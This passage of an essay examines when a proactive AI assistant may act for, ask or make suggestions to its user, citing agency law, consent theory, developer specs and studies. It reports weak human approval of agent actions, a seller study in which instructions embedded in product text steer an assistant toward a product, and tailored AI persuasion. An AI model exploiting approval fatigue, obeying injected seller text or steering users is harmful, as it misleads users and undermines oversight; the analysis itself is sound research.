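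*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes other research that trains models to choose directly whether to answer, ask or abstain. It adds that the best question is the one whose answer would most change the decision, which may not be about what the model is least sure of. It also notes that a warning sign helps only if it appears while someone can still recover from the mistake.

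### Two hundred actions a day

An assistant that takes 200 actions a day, each with a well-founded confidence of 97%, will get about six of them wrong. If the errors are independent, it will have an error-free day less than once a year. Each action may still have been worth taking based on its expected utility, but calculating that for one decision at a time leaves out the combined effect of the errors. Six strange messages in a day can harm the user more than six times as much as one, because her colleagues start to doubt everything sent in her name.

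Asking every time wouldn't work, because 200 questions a day would annoy her far more than 200 times as much as one. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested strict limits on the number of questions in customer-service tasks with simulated users. A limit of one to three questions per task cut the demands on the user's attention by 36% to 73%. The AI models kept 86% to 94% of their score, but this makes the limits look better than they were, because the models could do much of the work without asking anything. They kept only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking questions.

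The models differed more in how useful their questions were than in how many they asked. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues also tested an adapted version of Dong's method, which chose less valuable questions under the same limit than the models did unaided. Because they changed the method, this doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the method is sensitive to how a developer estimates the value of an answer.

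When a model in this study had used up its questions, it carried on without asking. That is reasonable if the user has set the task, but a proactive assistant that has run out of questions should do nothing or save a suggestion for later. Otherwise, a limit meant to protect the user's attention would let the assistant act without asking.

Errors also build up within a single task. If each of ten steps succeeds 97% of the time, all ten succeed only 74% of the time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's model, which covers single decisions, to chains of steps. Its method weighs the time the user spends checking against the time she would lose finding a mistake later and having the assistant redo the work. In one example, five steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the method schedules checks after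 the second, third and last.

In a study with 48 people, 81% preferred such checks to a single one at the end, and participants finished about 14% faster with them. However, the assistants were simulations with planted errors, and the method accounts only for time. It also assumes that the user can correct and redo a bad step, which is true of a shopping basket but not of a message sent to her manager. The assistant should therefore check with the user before any irreversible step, even if no check is scheduled then.

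### When people approve by habit

Asking a user who doesn't want lunch is worth 0.75 only if she reads the question and says no. If she taps "yes" without reading, the assistant sends her friend an acceptance she didn't want, and she has also been interrupted. Asking is then worth 0.05, which is less than accepting without asking.

Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, a coding assistant, approve 97% of its permission requests. That is almost the same as the rate for Kiro. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes part of the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. As with Kiro, the approval rate alone can't prove that users have stopped paying attention.

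A more informative test used dangerous commands. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Anthropic figures reported by the software blog Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read when they have a real choice to make. People may check a lunch invitation more carefully than a line of code because it is easier to understand, but they will probably also get tired of such requests.

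If we put the 13.6% into the lunch example with the irrecoverable reply, asking is now worth about −4.3 when the user doesn't want to go, and it isn't the best response at any probability. The assistant should do nothing up to 91% and accept above that, whereas with an attentive user it had to be 97% sure before accepting. Under the formula, oddly, the assistant should do more on its own the less the user reads, but a sensible designer would improve the questions instead.

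Clearer approval requests would help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding assistants damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session, and 31 involved requests that didn't show what the command would do. An assistant that writes to people would have the same problem if it showed a "Send reply" button without the reply's text or the recipient's name.

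Companies can also measure whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that software is more autonomous than its settings indicate if people approve its actions as a formality. It suggests showing reviewers proposed actions that contain a serious mistake, counting how many they catch, and making sure none take effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt more often. But users can interrupt only when they are watching, and a proactive assistant often works unobserved.

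Habit also makes a user's approvals a less reliable record for an assistant to learn from. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated clicks on "allow" may come from fatigue or a wish to get on with the task, and shouldn't count as evidence that the user wants the software to decide for her in future. If she has approved fifty lunch replies in a row, the assistant has learned only that she taps "yes". She might also tap it for the fifty-first reply, which is to the former partner.

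### Is permission a cost or a limit?

None of these formulas has a term for permission. In Horvitz's rule, p is the probability that the user has a goal, and she can have a goal without wanting the assistant to pursue it. Even if she is certain to accept the lunch invitation, she may want to write to her friend herself.

The simplest fix is to penalize acting without permission. Subtracting 0.2 from both values for accepting leaves 0.8 if she wants to go and 0 if she doesn't. Asking is then better than accepting however likely she is to want to go, because it is worth 0.85 if she does and 0.75 if she doesn't. Any penalty above 0.15, the amount deducted for asking, has the same effect. So while the user is available and pays attention, even a modest penalty makes the assistant behave as if permission were always required.

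The difference appears when she can't answer, for example because she is on a long flight. The assistant must then either accept or do nothing, and with a permission cost of 0.2 it should accept if it is more than 69% sure. A large enough benefit can outweigh any fixed permission cost. In the job case, applications for a post might close while she is in the air. If the same model that inferred she wanted to leave also rates the post as perfect for her, the calculation could favour applying in her name.

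If permission is a limit, it determines which responses are available, and the assistant uses expected utility only to choose among those. Several of the systems above combine weighing with limits. Gumbo's ban on irreversible steps is outside its formula, and the approval gate checks its forbidden list before anything else. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that a company's policy requires from their cap on questions, so an assistant can't skip one to avoid interrupting the user. Fu and colleagues want a fixed constraint to stop the formula from suppressing critical security warnings. These engineering choices aren't a moral argument, but they suggest that people who build such formulas don't want to rely on them for every decision.

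Strict limits can also prevent an assistant from helping. Suppose a thief is using the user's bank card while she is on a flight, and the assistant could freeze it. Freezing is easy to reverse and she would almost certainly want it, but a strict limit forbids it unless she has agreed beforehand. An assistant that weighed the lack of permission against the benefit of acting would rightly freeze the card, even if she had arranged nothing in advance. A defender of limits can reply that she could approve a short list of emergency measures when she sets the assistant up. That list could cover a stolen card, but not an emergency nobody thought of.

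For actions that reach other people, the limit still seems the better default. It occasionally makes the user miss a lunch or a deadline, but it doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of how much good the action would do. When the permission is vague, the assistant does have to judge how likely it is to cover the action. If she has told it to "deal with my diary", for example, that may or may not include accepting an invitation from someone she hasn't seen for years. The assistant can ask her if it is unsure. If she doesn't answer, it should leave the invitation unanswered, even if it is 99% sure that she would enjoy the lunch.

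## What gives an assistant authority to act on a goal the user never stated?

A husband who knows exactly how his wife will vote still isn't allowed to fill in her ballot. Similarly, if an assistant accepts a lunch invitation from the user's friend because it is 99% sure the user would enjoy going, it makes a promise in the user's name that she hasn't agreed to, even though its prediction is good.

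Suppose an assistant accepts a friend's invitation for its user, who never said she wanted to go. The assistant lacks the authority to act for her. If it had that authority, its acceptance would count as hers, and she would let her friend down by not turning up. Because it doesn't, her friend has only a message from a program. One person can gain authority to act for another by instruction, and arguably also through the other person's silence, later approval, or need for help when nobody can reach them.

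### Instructions given in advance

An explicit instruction such as "tell Ana yes" is the clearest source of authority, but a user who gives one has stated her goal. A standing instruction can cover goals she never states. If she tells her assistant to accept lunches with Ana whenever she is free, it may accept one for this Thursday even though she never mentioned that day. It only has to check that the invitation is from Ana and that the hour is free.

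The other two cases could work the same way. "If my sister is ever in hospital, get me on the next train" authorises a booking on a day the user hasn't foreseen. "Apply for any archivist's post in Leeds that pays more than mine" authorises an application for a job she hasn't seen. With instructions like these, the assistant has to find out whether something she described has happened instead of guessing her wishes. That is usually easier, and she can check its answer later.

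Standing instructions go out of date, though. She may have written the one about Ana before they quarrelled. And a setting that a company chose and she never read isn't an instruction from her, even if it appears on a page headed "your preferences".

### When silence counts

An assistant could save its user some effort by telling her it will accept Ana's invitation at noon unless she objects. If she says nothing, she might be giving tacit consent, which is consent given by staying silent or doing nothing.

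In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons describes a chairman who tells his board that he has moved the next meeting, asks for objections and hears none. Simmons argues that the members have consented by staying silent, but that silence counts as consent only under certain conditions. The silent person must know that somebody is asking for consent and that silence will give it. There must be a definite period for objecting, with a clear end. Objecting must be reasonably easy, and the consequences for the objector mustn't be severe.

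Simmons used these conditions against John Locke, who claimed that anyone who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. Most travellers don't know that they are being asked to consent. A company would repeat Locke's mistake if it treated a user's failure to switch off her assistant as consent to whatever the assistant does next.

The message about noon could meet the conditions, but only if she has read it. If her phone is at the bottom of a bag, her silence means nothing, so her time to object should start when she opens the message.

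The job case is harder. Suppose the assistant says it will decline the year-long project at five o'clock unless she objects. To explain her objection, she might have to write that she hasn't decided whether to leave. In a workspace that her employer manages, that reply could reach the people she is hiding her plans from. Objecting may then be too risky for her silence to count as consent. In the illness case, her silence might allow the assistant to buy a train ticket, but it can't allow the assistant to tell her manager about her sister's diagnosis, because nobody has asked her sister.

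### Consent in the mind and consent expressed

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or requires communication. Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander defend the first view in a pair of 1996 articles on the "moral magic" of consent, and Tom Dougherty defends the second in *Yes Means Yes* (2015). Suppose a woman has decided to let her flatmate borrow her bicycle, and he takes it before she has told him. On the first view he had her consent, although he was careless not to check, while on the second he took it without permission.

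The first view is more promising for a proactive assistant, because an assistant that read its user well enough could have her consent without her saying anything. But it would have to detect the right state of mind. Her calendar might show that she wants to have lunch with Ana, but not that she is content for software to accept the invitation. Often the user will have no attitude to detect. If she has never imagined her assistant answering her manager, she has no attitude to its declining a project, and the assistant lacks her consent on either view.

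### What she would have said

The assistant might still be confident that the user would have agreed if it had asked. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and the classic objection is that it isn't consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated this in the 1970s with an example about a painting. In his example, he would have sold the painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, but on Tuesday he learned that it was valuable. Nobody could force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday by proving that he would have accepted that price on Monday.

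Dworkin's painting example is a good warning for designers, because what a user would say to an assistant's proposal also depends on when the user is asked. A user who looks at job adverts after every bad meeting would agree to a job search late that night but turn it down the next morning.

David Enoch gives hypothetical consent a limited role in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He separates two senses of autonomy, sovereignty (having the last word about your own affairs) and non-alienation (living in line with your deep commitments). Hypothetical consent can't replace your last word, but it can matter for whether something done to you fits your commitments. An unconscious patient can't have the last word about an operation, but a surgeon who knows that the patient has always refused blood transfusions still treats her very differently from one who doesn't care.

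When the user is at her desk with her phone beside her, she can make the final decision about Ana's invitation, and predicting her decision is a poor substitute for asking her. If a thief is using her bank card while she is on a long flight, the assistant can't get her decision, but it can still act as she would want. Enoch's distinction helps explain why freezing the card seems right.

Predicting a refusal is also more useful than predicting consent. If the assistant expects the user to say no, it has a good reason not to act, even where an old instruction technically covers the action. If that prediction is wrong, usually the only harm is that she has to answer an unnecessary question.

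### Manifestations

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of US case law that many courts follow, sets out in detail when a human helper (the agent) has authority to act for someone else (the principal). The agent has actual authority when the principal's "manifestations" to him give him good reason to think that she wants him to act as he does. A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that expresses her meaning to others.

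Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a teaching note for law students, recommends checking whether an agent's belief is reasonable and whether it is based on the principal's manifestations. Even a reasonable, true belief therefore gives no authority if the agent got it from somewhere else. The belief must also be about what the principal wants the agent to do, not only about what she wants.

These rules don't apply directly to an AI assistant. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons, and its commentary treats computer programs as tools of whoever uses them. A court would probably examine what the user did with her software rather than apply a test of reasonable belief to the software itself. Designers can still borrow the rules, because they are a careful attempt to define when one party may act on its understanding of another's wishes.

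Conduct can be a manifestation. If a company director leaves her unopened post on her secretary's desk every morning, he can take it that she wants him to open it, because she puts it there for him. When she reads a letter at her own desk while he is in the room, he may learn just as much, but she hasn't told him anything. A user who spends a week looking at job adverts is more like the director reading her letter, even if she knows that her assistant sees her screen.

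The Institute's rule on creating authority requires a manifestation "to an agent" that expresses the principal's assent to the agent acting for her. The user's browsing meets neither requirement, because she didn't address it to the assistant and reading adverts doesn't express a wish for someone else to turn down a project. She could make some of her browsing count by agreeing a signal in advance. If she has told the assistant that a starred advert means "apply for this", starring one is a manifestation, much like raising a hand at an auction.

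Someone who wants assistants to do more can cite Section 2.02 of the Restatement, quoted in another Open Casebook text. It also lets an agent do what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives" as the agent reasonably understands them. A mechanic whom you ask to repair your brakes needn't ask before picking up a wrench. The casebook includes questions for students about whether he may order parts or open a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

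The rule extends a job that the principal has already given, so the word "objectives" doesn't authorize an assistant to act on a goal it has only inferred. If nobody has asked the mechanic to repair anything, picking up the wrench isn't incidental to any assigned task. The same section tells the agent to interpret what the principal said in light of circumstances the agent knows about, and watching the user helps with that. The table gives invented examples.

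| Case | What she has told it | What watching can fill in | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch | "Say yes to Ana when I'm free" | Whether she is free, and which café they usually choose | Accept an invitation from someone else |
| Job | "Collect archivist jobs for me" | The cities and salaries she looks at | Apply, or answer a recruiter |
| Illness | "Get me to my sister's by Friday" | Her nearest station and her railcard | Tell her manager why she is going |

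An assistant can also lose authority because of what it observes. Under the American Law Institute's text, authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent", even if the principal says nothing. If the assistant reads an angry exchange between the user and Ana, it should stop accepting Ana's invitations, although the user never withdrew the instruction. Observations too weak to justify starting are therefore enough to justify stopping. This difference is sensible because an assistant that stops can still ask the user whether to continue.

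### What other people are entitled to believe

Lawyers also recognise apparent authority, which protects outsiders. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone acts for the principal. Suppose the user's assistant has answered routine requests from her manager for six months and she has accepted every answer. When the assistant declines the project, the manager may reasonably take that as her decision, even if she never authorised it.

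In human agency, an act the principal didn't authorize can still bind her, and she can only complain to the agent afterwards. An assistant's user would have to complain to a company whose terms of service she has accepted. Withdrawing permission may not help at once either, because, according to the American Law Institute, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end his apparent authority. For example, a user can switch off automatic replies without her manager knowing that the assistant has lost permission to send them. An assistant could reduce the problem by saying in each message whether the user has seen it.

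### Approving afterwards

If the assistant accepts a lunch invitation without authority and the user then goes, she may have ratified the acceptance. Under the Restatement's rules on ratification, a person can adopt an act that another did in her name, which gives it the same effect as if she had authorised it beforehand. She can do so in words, or by conduct that makes sense only if she accepts the act. She must know the important facts, and she must adopt the whole act, not just the part she likes.

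The "act and report" response on the ladder relies on ratification whenever the user hasn't agreed to the action beforehand. The risk is small in the lunch case. In the job case, the user can ratify the refusal, but if she doesn't, her manager has still received the hint. In the illness case, she can't ratify on her sister's behalf. Ratification also comes too late to guide the assistant, which had no authority when it acted and relied on the user approving later.

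People sometimes accept an act because undoing it would be awkward. A user who would have said no to Ana may go along rather than cancel, and her assistant may then record a success. Agency law makes this more serious, because a principal who repeatedly lets unauthorised acts pass can end up authorising similar ones. A designer who follows that rule could add Simmons's conditions, so that past acceptance counts only if the user knew what the assistant was doing, knew that her silence would license more of it, and could have objected without trouble.

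### Managing the affairs of someone who can't be reached

Suppose a pipe bursts in a house whose owner is abroad, and a neighbour breaks in and calls a plumber. He has no instructions and can't wait for them. Roman lawyers called this *negotiorum gestio*, managing another person's affairs without a mandate, and legal systems in continental Europe still have rules for it. English law has no such general doctrine.

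The German Civil Code requires the neighbour to act in the owner's interest and in line with her actual or presumed wishes. He must tell her as soon as he can and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for her decision. If he should have realised that she wouldn't want him to step in, he is liable for any resulting damage, however careful he was. If he meets the conditions, he can recover his costs.

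Under the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that European legal scholars published in 2009, a helper has no reasonable ground for acting if he had a reasonable opportunity to find out what the other person wanted and didn't take it.

This doctrine covers emergencies for which nobody thought to approve a response in advance. Freezing the bank card during the flight fits well, if the assistant tells the user when she lands. The doctrine doesn't cover the lunch invitation, because losing it isn't an emergency and Ana can wait.

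Suppose applications for a post close during the flight. The user can't answer and might benefit from applying, but the assistant's only evidence that she wants to apply is its own reading of her browsing. If it saw the deadline the day before, it could have asked her then. An assistant that is always present has far more chances to ask than a neighbour who hears water running, so her being unreachable should less often excuse acting without asking. Booking the train to her sister is easier to justify, and a refundable reservation may be justified if the last seats are selling while she is in the air. Telling her manager isn't justified, since she can do that herself when she lands.

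The doctrine also separates the right to help someone from the power to make contracts for them. Under German law, a neighbour who signs a contract in the owner's name doesn't bind her unless she approves it. The French Civil Code, by contrast, requires her to honour commitments the neighbour made in her interest if the intervention was useful. A cautious designer would follow the German rule and choose emergency steps that commit the user to nothing, such as a freeze or a refundable booking.

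### For her own good

An assistant might also act for the user's good against what she seems to want. For example, it might hold back a job application that she asks it to send at midnight after a bad meeting.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows about the danger and harm is only possible, not certain, others should warn him and let him choose. The user about to send her application at midnight is in the second situation. She knows what she is sending, and the assistant has time to ask, "You've decided against this twice in the morning. Send it anyway?"

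Seana Shiffrin argued in a 2000 article that paternalism can consist in taking over someone else's decision because you think your judgement is better than hers. It needn't involve stopping her from doing anything. On this account, an assistant that declined a project so that its user could concentrate on her job search would be acting paternalistically, even if the decision turned out well. She might reasonably resent it for the same reason that people resent a relative who orders for them in restaurants, however well the relative chooses.

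However, an assistant that constantly asks also fails its user. Someone caring for a sick parent or recovering from a head injury may have connected an assistant because she can't face thirty small decisions a day. If the assistant brings every one of them back to her, it respects her choices but leaves her no better off, and she may miss a deadline while a question waits for her answer.

The reply is right that asking is a burden, but that is a better reason to ask about kinds of action than to act on guesses. After three questions about lunches with Ana, the assistant can ask whether it should handle all of them. The American Law Institute's rules on consent to otherwise disloyal conduct give a useful standard for such general permissions. The principal may consent to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent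 must act in good faith and tell her every material fact that he has reason to know would affect her judgement. "Answer my friends about lunch" would meet this standard. "Do whatever helps my career" would not, because it names no type of act and she couldn't foresee that it might cover a refusal to her manager.

A user might ask the assistant in advance to protect her from herself. On a calm Monday she says, "Never let me apply for anything after ten at night," and on Thursday at midnight she tells it to send an application. Under the Institute's rules, a principal can nearly always revoke authority, whatever she agreed earlier, and an agent must follow her lawful instructions. This favours Thursday's instruction. A short delay that she chose herself and that ends by morning is a reasonable compromise, because it gives Monday's instruction some effect and leaves the final decision with her.

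### The rules that developers write for their models

Three large developers have published documents that describe how their models should handle such questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of developers who build on its models, then users' requests. Quoted text, images and tool outputs have "No Authority" unless an instruction that has authority gives them some. This includes the sister's message and a screenshot of a job advert.

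This rule is mainly a defence against strangers who hide commands in web pages. It keeps the assistant from treating an email that contains "reply yes" as an order, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant may treat the email as evidence of what the user wants. OpenAI allows a user's history to override "guidelines", the lowest level of its rules, without her saying so. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. Her history can therefore change how the assistant does something for her. For tasks that depend on assumptions about her goals, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask "clarifying questions as appropriate", and it warns of an assistant that deletes all the files when told to clean up a desktop.

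The Spec's section "No other objectives" also limits the assistant to goals that its instructions entail. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that a model working as an agent should "fill in details autonomously" while controlling its side effects. Both fit the Restatement's idea of incidental acts. OpenAI published this edition of the Spec eleven months before it launched dots. A dot that looks for a refund nobody mentioned is a borderline case under these rules. The search is easier to justify if the user has given the dot a general job, such as keeping her household costs down.

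Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says more about unstated goals. It separates what a person asks for from her "final goals", the purpose behind the request. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. This is close to a rule that an inferred goal justifies a suggestion, at least within a task the user has set. The constitution also covers "background desiderata", which an unofficial *Glossary* defines as implicit standards a response should meet. As in the Spec, these standards affect how Claude does a task.

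The constitution also says Claude should avoid high-stakes actions on its own initiative that the people it works for have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked". Claude should therefore not take such an action if it predicts they would refuse, but the rule doesn't give it permission to act just because it predicts they would agree. On paternalism, Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

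On 14 September, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, guided by the idea that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*, 2026). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the code's clauses on scope. Autonomous work has an agreed stopping condition, and the model may not continue past it or restart without renewed authorisation. The model should have no more access to a system than it needs, and it should tell people before running long-lasting operations. Files, web pages and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. If the model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it should leave the task unfinished.

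The stopping condition goes further than anything quoted here from the other two documents, and it directly addresses an assistant that keeps helping after its task is done. An assistant that has booked the train has finished, and would need new permission to write to the manager, even if that seemed the obvious next step. But the code is a draft, and Microsoft wasn't using it in training when it opened the consultation. It planned a revised version towards the end of the year to guide models from 2027. Hennis also points out that the code covers Microsoft's own models, not the others it hosts, so a user may not know which rules apply to the feature she is using.

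Microsoft ranks the policies of "operators", the organisations that deploy its models, above users' preferences, much as OpenAI ranks developers. In the job case, the operator may be the user's employer. If that employer has told the assistant to accept reasonable project offers on behalf of staff, the policy would outrank her wish to decide for herself. Human agents face a stricter rule when they act for both sides of a transaction. The American Law Institute requires them to tell each principal about the other, disclose what would reasonably affect each one's judgement, and deal fairly with both. An assistant couldn't fully meet that standard here, because it would have to tell the manager that she has been reading job adverts, the fact most likely to affect the manager's judgement. It should therefore tell her whom else it works for and let her answer the offer herself.

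## When is even a suggestion too much?

An assistant can't control who sees a suggestion on its user's screen, and the suggestion can change what she thinks and chooses before she accepts anything. Designers, including Gumbo's, still tend to treat suggesting as the safe choice when an assistant may not act for its user, for example when it may not decline a project for her but can suggest that she decline it.

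### Coupons for a teenager

The best-known story of a suggestion reaching the wrong person comes from The New York Times' *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012). Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, studied the purchases of women on the store's baby-shower registry and found about 25 products that together predicted pregnancy. Target could then time its coupons to the stage of a woman's pregnancy. About a year later, according to the article, a man complained at a store near Minneapolis that his daughter, who was in high school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager rang to apologise again, the father said he had since learned that she was due in August.

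The story may not be true, and if it is, it may have nothing to do with Pole's model. Its only source is an unnamed employee. Target told the reporter, Charles Duhigg, that almost everything he planned to publish was inaccurate, but wouldn't say what was wrong. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak about the model and told Duhigg about the talk. Siegel considers the link between the model and the girl's coupons unsubstantiated. He also notes that Target hid baby offers among unrelated ones, so her father should have noticed nothing odd. But by Duhigg's account, Target began hiding them only after some women had reacted badly, so the girl's coupons may have come earlier. *Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (AI Incident Database, 2020) adds that coupons sent at random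 would also have reached some pregnant girls whose fathers didn't know.

These doubts are mostly about how good the model was. A father can infer from a coupon that his daughter is pregnant however the store chose it, and false alarms may make the problem worse. Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, quotes the data analyst Kaiser Fung on the countless women who got such coupons and weren't pregnant. An employee described to Duhigg an invented shopper with an 87% chance of being pregnant. Of every hundred women like her, thirteen would not be pregnant, but their families might still wonder whether they were.

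Other people may see an assistant's suggestions when they appear on a locked phone, a shared family tablet, or a laptop connected to a projector. Gumbo told one participant in its five-day test that it had scheduled reminders so that he could discreetly watch a college sports game during working hours. No reminder came because Gumbo had no access to his notifications, but if one had appeared while he was sharing his screen, everyone in the meeting would have found out about the game.

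### Seeing it in writing

Even when nobody else is looking, the user may not want to read what the assistant has concluded. In the email study, GUM inferred from one person's food deliveries that they valued convenience and would pay for it. Shaikh and colleagues call such statements somewhat blunt. One comment was that a statement wasn't wrong, but it felt "kind of weird seeing this in writing". In the five-person study, GUM correctly recorded that a participant was struggling to fix bugs in a research project, but the participant found such statements judgmental. Another wanted to hide statements about their abilities: "Even if they were true! Just show me the suggestions."

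Others reacted differently. One participant felt validated when GUM inferred that unread emails might be causing them stress. GUM also recorded that another participant was unhappy with their job, much as the assistant does in the job case. That participant marked the statement as correct and found statements of this kind entertaining, but might have found them less so if their employer had managed the computer.

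All these statements were true, but people may still not want to see them. Someone who half suspects that she is unhappy at work may not want to face the question between meetings. Shaikh and colleagues found that uncomfortably accurate statements often had low confidence scores, so an assistant that showed only its most confident conclusions would happen to hide some of them.

The researchers leave open whether an assistant should show its conclusions as they are, soften them or hide them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the conclusions in notes that the user can read and correct at any time, and to leave them out of the suggestions.

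### How a suggestion steers

A nudge arranges options in a way that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. The standard example is a default. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) reports that automatic enrolment in American retirement plans raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) explains that keeping a preselected option takes no deliberation. A reply the assistant has already written probably works similarly. The user can send "Yes, see you then" with one tap, but she has to compose a refusal herself.

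The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues in *'Hypernudge'* (2016) that personalised software is much more powerful than a fixed nudge such as a speed hump, because it keeps adjusting to what each person does. If a driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, the program works out a new route from wherever the car has gone. Few drivers mind, since they chose the destination. In the job case, the assistant has only guessed that the user wants to leave. If she dismisses its offer to watch for job adverts, and it then offers to update her CV and later to compare her salary with other people's, it is steering her towards a resignation she may never have planned.

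An assistant can also time its suggestions for when the user is easiest to influence. The New York Times article describes research from the 1980s which found that people's shopping habits are easier to change around a marriage, a divorce or a move, so retailers want to know about such events. An assistant that reads a user's calendar and messages may know when she has just come out of a bad meeting and would be most receptive to job adverts.

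In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) measured how much personal tailoring adds to an AI's influence. They asked 240 people who had invested before to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. No ranking was clearly best, and the AI argued for one that the researchers had assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their work, age and household. Everyone received the same evidence, and the researchers told the AI to keep reminding people that the decision was theirs.

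Of those who heard tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. They also moved closer to the AI's ranking, by an average of 1.48 out of a possible 4, compared with 0.98 without tailoring. But tailoring made no detectable difference to how much they trusted the AI or how good they thought its advice was. A company that checked only its users' satisfaction would therefore miss this kind of steering.

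The experiment is a limited guide to proactive assistants. The participants had agreed to a conversation about shares, and tailoring didn't change how likely they said they were to invest in each company. One unprompted line on a screen may influence a user much less than a conversation, although an assistant can show a similar line every day.

*Self++* (2026), a proposal for AI in augmented reality, recommends telling users when the system has highlighted an option and why, and letting them opt out or adjust the strength of the guidance. It requires consent for high-stakes nudges. Explanations may not be enough, since the participants in Rahman's experiment noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but were still swayed. Yeung doubts that notice and consent can justify such techniques, partly because hardly anyone reads the notices. She also points out that a sign explaining why a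 cafeteria put the healthy food at the front would probably weaken the effect. Designers could therefore ask, as a rough test, whether a suggestion would still work if the user knew why it had appeared. If it wouldn't, the assistant shouldn't make it.

### Suggestions that serve a seller

Steering is more worrying when somebody other than the user benefits. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a seller can get an otherwise honest assistant to promote its product. The seller knew nothing about the user and couldn't alter the assistant. It controlled only the text attached to its own product, and it used that text to give general instructions to any assistant that read it. The assistant, which could consult the user's notes and preferences, compared three options and could recommend one. An AI model playing the user then made the final choice. The researchers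 ran 144 cases under each condition in three simulated settings, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six different models as the user.

When the seller's instructions replaced neutral text, the share of cases in which simulated users chose the seller's product rose from about 10% to 87% in one setting, from about 16% to 63% in another, and from about 27% to 61% in the third. The instructions also helped products that were worse than their rivals, although users chose these less often than the better ones.

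The most effective part was having the assistant connect the product to what it knew about the user. When the researchers replayed 43 recommendations, users accepted 56% of them without this connection and 91% with it. Doubling the length of the unconnected version raised acceptance only to 60%. Users rejected every recommendation for a configuration that didn't fit their needs.

Wang and colleagues also ran 25 longer conversations about requests such as attending an event or taking on unpaid work. Full approval rose from two cases (8%) to six (24%). When the user resisted, the assistant's next reply still supported the request 31% of the time, up from 21%.

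Every user was simulated, so these percentages don't show how often real people would give in. The products always met the user's basic requirements, and the study didn't test defences. But Rahman's human participants also responded to arguments tied to their own lives, which makes the basic mechanism plausible.

Ordinary safeguards would struggle to catch this, because the seller never learns anything about the user, the assistant reads only what it is allowed to read, and the user approves the purchase herself. To judge the recommendation, she would need to know whose text had shaped it. The company that makes the assistant may also have its own interests. Yeung is mainly concerned with firms that steer their users for profit, and a firm that earned money from purchases made through its assistant could steer them without a seller's instructions.

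### The cost of saying nothing

An assistant that kept quiet would avoid all these problems, but it would also withhold help that people want. Two participants in the Gumbo study benefited from help they hadn't asked for. One had never worked out how to turn on Gmail notifications until Gumbo wrote a guide. The other had been putting off a podcast that an adviser had recommended. This participant called Gumbo's attempt to connect the podcast to their work garbage, but it got them to listen, and they then worked on the topic for hours.

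Keeping an inference from the user can also be worse than telling her. She can't dispute a conclusion that steers her unseen. Target did something similar when it put lawn mowers next to nappies and wineglasses next to baby clothes so that the baby offers looked random. An executive told Duhigg that pregnant women used the coupons as long as they didn't think anyone had spied on them. (Fung has a duller explanation, which is that Target knew many of the recipients weren't pregnant.)

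If the executive's account is right, Target's method was concealment rather than tact, because it depended on customers believing something false. A tactful host who guesses that a guest is pregnant may put out juice beside the wine and say nothing. If the guest asks, the host can admit the guess without spoiling the gesture. An assistant can likewise leave an inference unspoken if it gives the true reason when the user asks why she is seeing a suggestion. It shouldn't use an inference if it would have to hide that reason.

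### Wording an offer for an employer's screen

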